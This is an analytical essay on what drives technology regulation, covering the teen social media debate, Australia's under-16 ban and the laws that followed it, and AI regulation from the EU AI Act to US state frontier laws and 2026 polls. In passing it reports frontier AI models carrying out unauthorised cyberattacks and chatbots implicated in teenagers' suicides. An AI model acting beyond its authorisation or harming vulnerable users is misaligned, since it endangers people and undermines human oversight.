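In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. In one study, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both findings rely on girls' own judgements of how the app affected them, which are weak evidence of its effects.

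The documents did more damage to trust because they suggested that managers had known about possible harm to teenagers and played it down in public. Later findings also gave reason for distrust. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported on eight large services and found that many checked a new user's age only by asking for it, according to Medianet (2025).

### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

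Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case that social media harms children in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2010 to 29 per cent in 2021. Self-harm among girls rose in several other English-speaking countries over roughly the same period. Haidt blames smartphones and social media, which he thinks disrupt children's sleep and attention and reduce their time with friends. He recommends keeping children off social media until they are 16.

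Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that the science did not support this. Two trends can rise together for unrelated reasons, and teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online.

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, analysed surveys of 355,358 British and American adolescents. They ran thousands of versions of the analysis so that no single choice of method would decide the result. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt objected that they had combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, he puts the correlation at 0.15 to 0.20, or about 2 to 4 per cent of the variation.

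Small correlations like these are compatible with harm that parents would care about. Suppose 20 out of 100 girls who seldom use social media have serious symptoms of depression, compared with 31 out of 100 heavy users. The correlation is about 0.13, so heavy use explains only 1.6 per cent of the variation, but heavy users are about one and a half times as likely to have serious symptoms.

*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) is a cohort study of Australians aged 12 to 18. Among girls of about 12 or 13, those who used social media for at least two hours a day had about 11 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 girls a year later than those who used it for less than an hour (reported in Cunningham, 2026, *Young teens risk mental health harm after one year of social media*). The heavy use came before the researchers measured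 the symptoms, but heavy users may have differed in other ways, such as having more trouble at home.

Experiments largely avoid that problem. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and the participants' well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. In a trial of about 35,000 people before the 2020 election, well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook for six weeks and by 0.04 among those who left Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.09, which could have been due to chance. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch answered that Ferguson had mixed longer trials, which more often found benefits, with trials so short that people may still have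 been missing their apps.

Most of these trials involved adults, and each person gave up an app that their friends still used. Haidt thinks much of the harm is collective. A girl who quits alone loses touch with her friends but might be better off if her whole class quit. Luca Braghieri and two co-authors came closer to testing this by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook was then a website for college students and very different from the apps teenagers use now.

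The main reviews disagree partly because some assess whether social media has been proven safe and others whether it has been proven harmful. The US Surgeon General said in 2023 that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. Seven months later, a committee of the US National Academies found that research had not shown it to change adolescents' health across the population, which can be true even if the Surgeon General was right. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews of reviews have found only small associations. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) links the risk more to harmful content, compulsive use and a teenager's own vulnerability than to total screen time.

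When Britain passed its Act in 2023, it could cite a coroner's finding about a particular kind of content, and the Act's rules for children are mostly about content. Australia's 2024 law depended on the broader claim that social media itself harms young teenagers, which researchers still disputed.

### Australia's minimum age

Haidt's book influenced the Australian law directly. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, said his wife had read it and told him to do something. He asked Robert French, a former chief justice, to draft a state law, and French proposed banning children under 14 from social media and requiring parents' consent at 14 and 15. News Corp's newspapers and a group called 36 Months campaigned for a higher limit. In November 2024 the federal government chose a minimum age of 16, with no exception for parental consent.

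Parliament passed the law on 29 November, eight days after the government introduced it. A Senate inquiry gave the public one day to comment. More than 140 academics and organisations had signed a letter opposing a ban, and a parliamentary committee on social media had not recommended one. In YouGov polls, support for the ban rose from 61 per cent in August to 77 per cent in November.

This case fits the strong claim well. Public concern came before the draft, and the law was stricter than French's proposal and than many experts wanted. But the polls measured support for a ban, not dread, and support grew after both main parties had endorsed one. News Corp also had a commercial dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which had announced in March 2024 that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. The dispute gave News Corp's newspapers a motive besides children's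 welfare, though it does not prove that their campaign was insincere.

The technology companies mostly lost. The government had planned to exempt YouTube, but dropped the plan in July 2025 after the regulator advised against it and rival platforms complained. The law came into force on 10 December 2025. It requires ten platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still view some content without an account.

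*Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a government-commissioned survey in which about 14 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming behaviour and more than half had experienced online bullying. The survey appeared in 2025, after the vote. The law only partly addresses these dangers, because grooming and bullying also happen in private messages and online games, most of which it exempts.

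### Early results in Australia

In January 2026 the regulator announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been spare or unused. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, is more informative.

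| Measure | Just before the ban | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who supported the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

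Account ownership fell by about a fifth. Children most often said they still had an account because the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. The children's sleep, self-esteem and well-being did not change, but this is a weak test of Haidt's theory because most of them were still using social media.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used a regression discontinuity design with 408 adolescents. People just under and just over 16 are much alike, so a law that worked should produce a jump in social media use at that age. The researchers found no clear jump, but they had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those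 over 16.

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) examined why teenagers ignored the ban. Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the theory of availability cascades, is one of its co-authors. The study found that only about a quarter of those affected were complying after four months. Teenagers said they would stop using social media only if about two-thirds of their peers did. They also saw those who complied as less popular, which makes it harder to reach that share.

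By August the government was responding by considering a stronger law with tougher powers and penalties, while the companies urged caution about the early data (iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* (2026)).

### The countries that followed

Indonesia's ban for under-16s took effect in March 2026 and Malaysia's in June. Brazil began requiring platforms to link under-16s' accounts to their parents' accounts. Turkey passed a ban for under-15s in April, and French deputies and senators had agreed on one by July. China had been restricting minors' screen time since 2019, before Australia's ban.

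Britain announced a social media ban for under-16s on 15 June (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). The government plans to use Australia's model from spring 2027. It cites a consultation in which nine in ten parents supported the ban to justify it (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Fact sheet*, 2026). Consultations attract people with strong views, so this figure probably overstates support.

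Fear alone is a poor explanation for why so many countries acted within months of each other. Australia had given them a design to copy and had shown that a government could defy the companies and keep parents' support. The other countries did not wait to learn whether the design worked. Britain, for example, announced its ban nine days before Barnes and colleagues published their results.

### Why American federal law moved less

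In a 2023 Pew survey, 81 per cent of American adults supported requiring parents' consent before a minor could open a social media account. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, a few months after Haugen testified to them. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The companies lobbied against the bill, some Republicans feared censorship, and civil liberties groups feared that officials would use it to suppress material for gay and transgender teenagers.

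States went further, starting with Utah, which passed the first law requiring parents' consent in 2023. Others followed, but federal judges struck down such laws in Arkansas and Ohio in early 2025. The judges applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed it in 2011.

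The courts then became more receptive. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages, using a more lenient test. That ruling concerned material that minors have no right to see, unlike most social media posts. But in August the Court let Mississippi enforce its social media law while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14. Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s to start in January 2026, and Nebraska scheduled a parental consent law for July.

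Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, though its High Court recognises an implied freedom of political communication. Reddit and a campaign group argued in November 2026 that the ban violates this freedom (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). As with the 1995 pornography scare, American legislators could pass restrictions more easily than keep them in force. But free-speech law does not fully explain Congress's inaction, since the House could have passed the Senate's bill and let the courts judge it.

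### Dread, experience and distrust

Parents see their children use social media every day, and often use it themselves, so much of their concern comes from direct experience of lost sleep, bullying or arguments over phones. By contrast, many people dread nuclear power without ever having been near a reactor. Some of the concern about social media is also second-hand. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 48 per cent of American teenagers said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 per cent said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally.

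Parents may also want a common age limit without being especially frightened. In the official evaluation of the Australian ban, the share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 per cent before the ban to 17.3 per cent afterwards. In a 2023 experiment, Bursztyn and other colleagues found that American students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok on their own, but on average would have paid for everyone at their college to leave together.

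Fear does not always lead people to support a ban. Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in the Australian case, told reporters she was "fiercely afraid" of the problems social media presented. But she opposed the ban because she thought it would leave young people without knowing how to deal with them.

Distrust of the companies explains the demand for disclosure and liability better than dread does. More than 40 American states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about the risks to children. The British Act requires large platforms to publish summaries of their risk assessments. An age limit is a less obvious response to distrust, because Australia's law relies on the companies to find and remove underage users.

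## Artificial intelligence rules, 2021 to December 2026

The European Union proposed a law on artificial intelligence (AI) in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made the technology familiar to most people. In December 2026 the United States still had no general federal law on AI, although about two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation.

From 2021 to 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned jumped after ChatGPT appeared and then stopped rising, but most American AI laws came later.

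| Year | More concerned than excited | New harm on record | Main legal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Biased decisions about benefits and arrests | EU proposes the AI Act |
| 2022 | 38% | More of the same | EU governments agree their position |
| 2023 | 52% | Fraud with cloned voices | US executive order |
| 2024 | 51% | First US lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after using a chatbot | EU adopts the AI Act; California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
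| 2025 | 50% | More such lawsuits | Trump repeals the order; California and New York pass laws |
| 2026 | Other polls only | Mass-produced sexual images; unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models | EU delays part of its Act; Illinois passes a law |

Harm from AI is harder to track than opinion about AI. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a public database of AI incidents, counted 149 in 2023 and 233 in 2024. The database relies mostly on news reports, so the count can rise simply because journalists pay more attention. A fake video of a politician and a death each count as one incident. The best-documented harms are biased decisions, fraud and sexual images made without consent. Several families also blame chatbots for suicides, but the companies dispute these claims.

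### The European Union's AI Act

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, would have to check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight before putting them on the market. The main requirement for chatbots was that companies tell users they were dealing with a machine. Most other AI would face no new requirements.

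These rules targeted familiar harms rather than catastrophe. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority had wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. Ursula von der Leyen had already promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she became president of the European Commission, so the scandal cannot explain the law's origin.

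ChatGPT did change the content of the EU's AI Act. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists a chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that Parliament and the Council made to the proposal. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The Act became law in mid-2024.

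### Whether distrust put AI on Europe's agenda

In *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024) offer an explanation close to the weak claim. They divide the history of a new technology into five phases: laissez-faire, awareness, politicisation, regulation and cool-off. They argue that distrust makes a technology more likely to move from awareness to politicisation, but that distrust is not enough by itself and other causes can have the same effect.

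They use discourse analysis, which here means reading official documents for the reasons politicians gave. The word "trust" appears seven times in the Commission's 19-page AI strategy of April 2018 and 145 times in a 41-page report that its expert group published a year later. The argument is that distrust is probably present when officials say trust must be built.

This is weak evidence. The expert group's report was called *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, so the word was bound to recur. Officials may also talk about trust because they want people to adopt a technology. Guitton and his co-authors used no opinion surveys, although a suitable one existed. A 2017 Eurobarometer survey suggests that Europeans were wary of AI but not hostile to it. In that survey, 61 per cent had a positive view of robots and AI and 30 per cent a negative one, but 88 per cent thought the technology needed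 careful management and 72 per cent thought it took people's jobs.

The same documents suggest that the EU also wanted to keep Europe competitive in AI. When EU leaders asked the Commission in October 2017 to act, they wanted European industry to keep a leading role. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission warned that Europe "risks losing out" on the opportunities of AI. Guitton and colleagues acknowledge this "fear of missing out", and on its *AI Act* page the Commission still presents the law both as a response to risk and as a way for Europe to lead.

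Dread also explains the timing poorly. In 2014 the BBC reported Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind, but governments did very little. According to Guitton et al., politicians began to act only in 2016, after a Google program beat a champion at the board game Go.

To test whether distrust was a cause, the researchers looked for a technology that people did not distrust. They chose supermarket self-checkouts, which nobody had tried to regulate at EU level. A single example is weak evidence, and self-checkouts are far less powerful than AI. The example also suggests only that technologies people trust stay out of politics, not that technologies people distrust enter it. To test the second claim, the researchers would have had to look for technologies that people distrusted and politicians ignored.

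### Delays and a new ban in 2026

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's strictest requirements. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. One reason was that companies had no technical standards to follow. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish the first standard until October 2026.

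The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). The Council gave final approval by the end of the month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes also simplified the obligations of smaller organisations (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only gained time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

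The same law banned "nudifier" tools, which make naked images of real people without their consent, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not included this ban when it proposed the changes in November 2025. Weeks later, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced huge numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. The scandal led lawmakers to add a clause to a bill already under way, as the elixir deaths of 1937 had, and the clause addressed the harm directly. But the rest of the bill loosened or delayed the rules.

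### Open letters and an executive order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. That May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

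President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about their safety tests if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used. It also told agencies to address more familiar problems, such as discrimination and fraud. The experts' alarm and the jump in public concern both came before the order, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

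Donald Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, although Americans were no less worried about AI than when Biden had signed it. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation.

Congress did pass a narrower law that year. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Soon afterwards the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

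### California, New York and Illinois

With Congress doing little, states began to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. State Senator Scott Wiener of California introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them if their carelessness led to a disaster.

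OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic won several amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

It is hard to tell whether the veto of SB 1047 defied public opinion. A YouGov poll for one of the bill's sponsors found that 78 per cent of American voters supported it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent of respondents in favour and 46 per cent against. Few people had heard of the bill, so answers depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

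Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener put similar provisions in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups opposed it. Its main requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, began as a stricter bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to replace much of the text with provisions modelled on California's, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. A political fund backed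 by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already chosen Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

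| Bill | Safety plan | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Required, with a way to shut the model down | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Must be published | 15 days | Not required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Must be published | 72 hours | Not required | Takes effect in January 2027 |
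| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Set by the law | Yearly from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The final laws omit the toughest provisions of the early bills, on shutting models down and withholding dangerous ones. This looks like client politics, though Newsom's objections to SB 1047 differed from the industry's, and safety groups were organised too.

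Public distrust of some companies may have led them to want rules. Guitton and colleagues describe a precedent in the 1920s, when American aviation companies lobbied for federal regulation because passengers and investors were afraid of flying.

### Chatbots and children

The tragedy narrative better fits the laws on chatbots and children. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. In January 2025 Senator Steve Padilla of California introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI. Newsom signed SB 243 in October.

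SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue. These provisions closely match what the parents said had gone wrong.

The deaths led to a law within a year of the first lawsuit, but on the day Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. That bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored the bill, and technology companies had lobbied against it. Newsom said it might lead to a total ban on minors using the chatbots.

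### Opinion in 2026

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, for the much-quoted total of 73 per cent. People can be "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen without fearing it much, so the 38 per cent is a better measure of dread.

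Distrust was more common than strong fear. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Three in ten wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Fifty-two per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

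In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Someone could give that answer because of lost jobs or electricity bills, without fearing a catastrophe.

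According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. Over the same period, the share who put AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 to 21 per cent. Navigator is a progressive group, but its politics would not easily explain such a rise between its own polls, so the trends are more useful here than the single figures.

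Most people who wanted regulation in October probably already wanted it the previous December. Their attention to the subject changed more than their opinion of it. Even then, far fewer people named AI as a priority than named the cost of living, which 61 per cent chose.

### The resignation, the midterms and Congress

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month that public attention to the risk had surged. The share of people in Navigator Research's polls who called AI a priority rose from 11 per cent in August to 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October.

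The resignation fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event only loosely. It was sudden and drew attention to a possible danger, but it did not harm anyone or threaten a particular place. Other events may also have contributed to the rise. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. It was also election season, and many candidates were campaigning about data centres.

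The main bills in Congress predated the September alarm. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), they wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing it. The draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies and frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

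Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The two representatives and other sponsors then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, depending on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

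Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. According to the newsletter *Transformer*, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and the industry's campaign groups did poorly while those favouring safety rules did well. Democrats plan bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules.

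Some newer proposals go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. That committee was pro-industry, which makes it an odd model for a cautious regulator, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

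Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, expects little from Congress. He told his followers that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them. His charge fits some of the bargaining over state laws, but AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours regulation, while the fund that opposed Bores had raised more than $100 million.

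### What people worry about and what the rules cover

About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The frontier laws deal with the first concern, but neither they nor the FRONTIER Act would do much to save jobs. Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 job cuts announced in the United States in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is a small share of all job cuts, and companies may blame AI to make ordinary cost-cutting seem modern. Even so, if laws followed the most widespread fears, more laws would deal with work.

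Data centres are a more ordinary political issue. People can see the buildings and their electricity bills, so they are reacting to a cost they already pay or expect to pay soon. Senator Chuck Schumer, who is expected to become majority leader, says protecting consumers from higher energy costs is one of his priorities. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio is planning a single bill on the centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy.

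Loss of control over AI has inspired more detailed legislation than job losses have, even though hardly anyone has experienced it and there are no known deaths from an AI system escaping human control. This is largely because researchers and safety groups had spent years working out what they wanted the law to require.

Poll questions can hide these differences. In Navigator Research's October survey, 44 per cent chose "safety and security" as one of their top two concerns about AI, compared with 35 per cent each for the economy and the effects on society. But the safety category combined scams and cyberattacks with AI threatening humanity, so someone worried about scams would have given the same answer as someone who feared extinction.

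### Panic or shared concern

Marc Andreessen, whose firm opposed SB 1047, argued in a 2023 essay that fear of AI was a "moral panic". He compared it to earlier panics about new technologies and said that some company leaders were exploiting it to get rules that would keep out competitors. The argument resembles Thierer's account of technopanics. The long gap between frightening predictions and documented harm gives it some support, as does the fact that large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But the main state laws exempt small developers from most requirements, which weakens the claim that the laws were designed to keep competitors out.

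Many experts share the concern about AI, so it would be misleading to describe AI rules as a victory of public fear over expert opinion. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. In the 1970s, by contrast, experts thought the risk from nuclear power was far smaller than the public did.

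People can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it. In surveys that Pew published in 2025, 56 per cent of American AI experts expected the technology to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

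Expert predictions of AI catastrophe are forecasts rather than measured harm, even when the experts agree. Researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate the odds from, and those who answer surveys may be more worried than those who do not. Some signatories of the 2023 statement also ran companies that were racing to build the technology they warned about. The rules on catastrophic risk are precautionary, and a good case for them has to rest on the experts' reasons rather than on how many of them agree.

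### The four tests

The timing of the EU's AI Act counts against the strong claim, because the Commission proposed it before there was much public alarm. The American bills on frontier developers came after public concern jumped in 2023, as both claims would predict. But concern was flat when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and when he signed SB 53 a year later, so a change in fear cannot explain why only the second became law. The bills before Congress follow the pattern of the draft on file, because members had written them months before the attention of September 2026.

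The strictness test also counts against the strong claim. A threat to human survival is about as dreadful as a hazard can be, yet American law mostly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents. The outright bans apply to material such as sexual images made without consent, which have already hurt many people. Europe's demanding rules for high-risk systems cover hiring and public benefits, uses that few people would call catastrophic.

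Among the AI rules, the content of the law on children and chatbots best supports the view that fear drives regulation, because deaths came before the bill and its provisions addressed those deaths. However, measured harm explains that law at least as well as fear does. The rules for frontier developers address a fear that many people have, but experts and safety groups chose the provisions, and governors and companies weakened them.

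Comparing countries is the hardest test for the strong claim. In a 25-country survey that Pew conducted in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, one of the highest shares. The lowest was 16 per cent, in South Korea. But South Korea had passed a general AI law in December 2024, with rules on labelling, high-impact uses and the safety of very large models. Its fines are small, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any, so the law is not severe. Surveys usually find great enthusiasm for AI in China, which since 2023 has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security. The Chinese government's wish to control political speech explains these requirements better than public fear does.

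## What the earlier cases predict about the timing and content of AI rules

Writers on AI policy have drawn different lessons from the same few technologies. The American research organisation RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and noted that people already use such comparisons to justify the rules they want. Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* recommends focusing on a technology's effects instead of "broad-based fears" about it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change calls for rapid lawmaking. Most of this is advice to governments, but the record of earlier technologies is better suited to testing predictions about what governments will do.

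### Earlier attempts to draw lessons

*Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a George Washington University paper, uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet to consider whether AI needs an entirely new framework or whether existing agencies and principles could handle at least some of the risks. Each of the three technologies was regulated differently. Congress gave the Commerce Department power over pilots and aircraft in 1926, then created a separate aviation agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Existing agencies took responsibility for genetic engineering, and websites received legal protection from lawsuits. These cases are useful as a list of options, but they do not predict which one Congress would choose for AI.

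*What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, 2009) argues that a single incident can destroy public trust that took years to build. Its examples are Three Mile Island, StarLink maize and the death of Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager in a 1999 gene therapy trial. All three damaged confidence in the technology and its regulators, but none led to a major new federal statute. Losing public trust therefore seems to harm an industry more reliably than it leads to new laws.

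Marchant and colleagues also thought that a regulatory scheme was necessary to keep the public's trust. Such a scheme may help, but it is not enough. European shoppers turned against genetically modified crops years after Europe began requiring approval for them.

Public concern about injuries can depend heavily on what caused them. In 2006 dozens of Germans reported breathing problems after using a new bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano", and several went to hospital. Campaigners called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Concern quickly faded after the German government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, even though the injuries were no less real.

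The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* also emphasizes blame. It predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame one laboratory for millions of deaths. Some people expect an AI disaster to change little, because Covid killed millions without leading to serious preparation for the next pandemic. The post points out that most people saw Covid as a natural event, whereas an AI disaster would have a company behind it.

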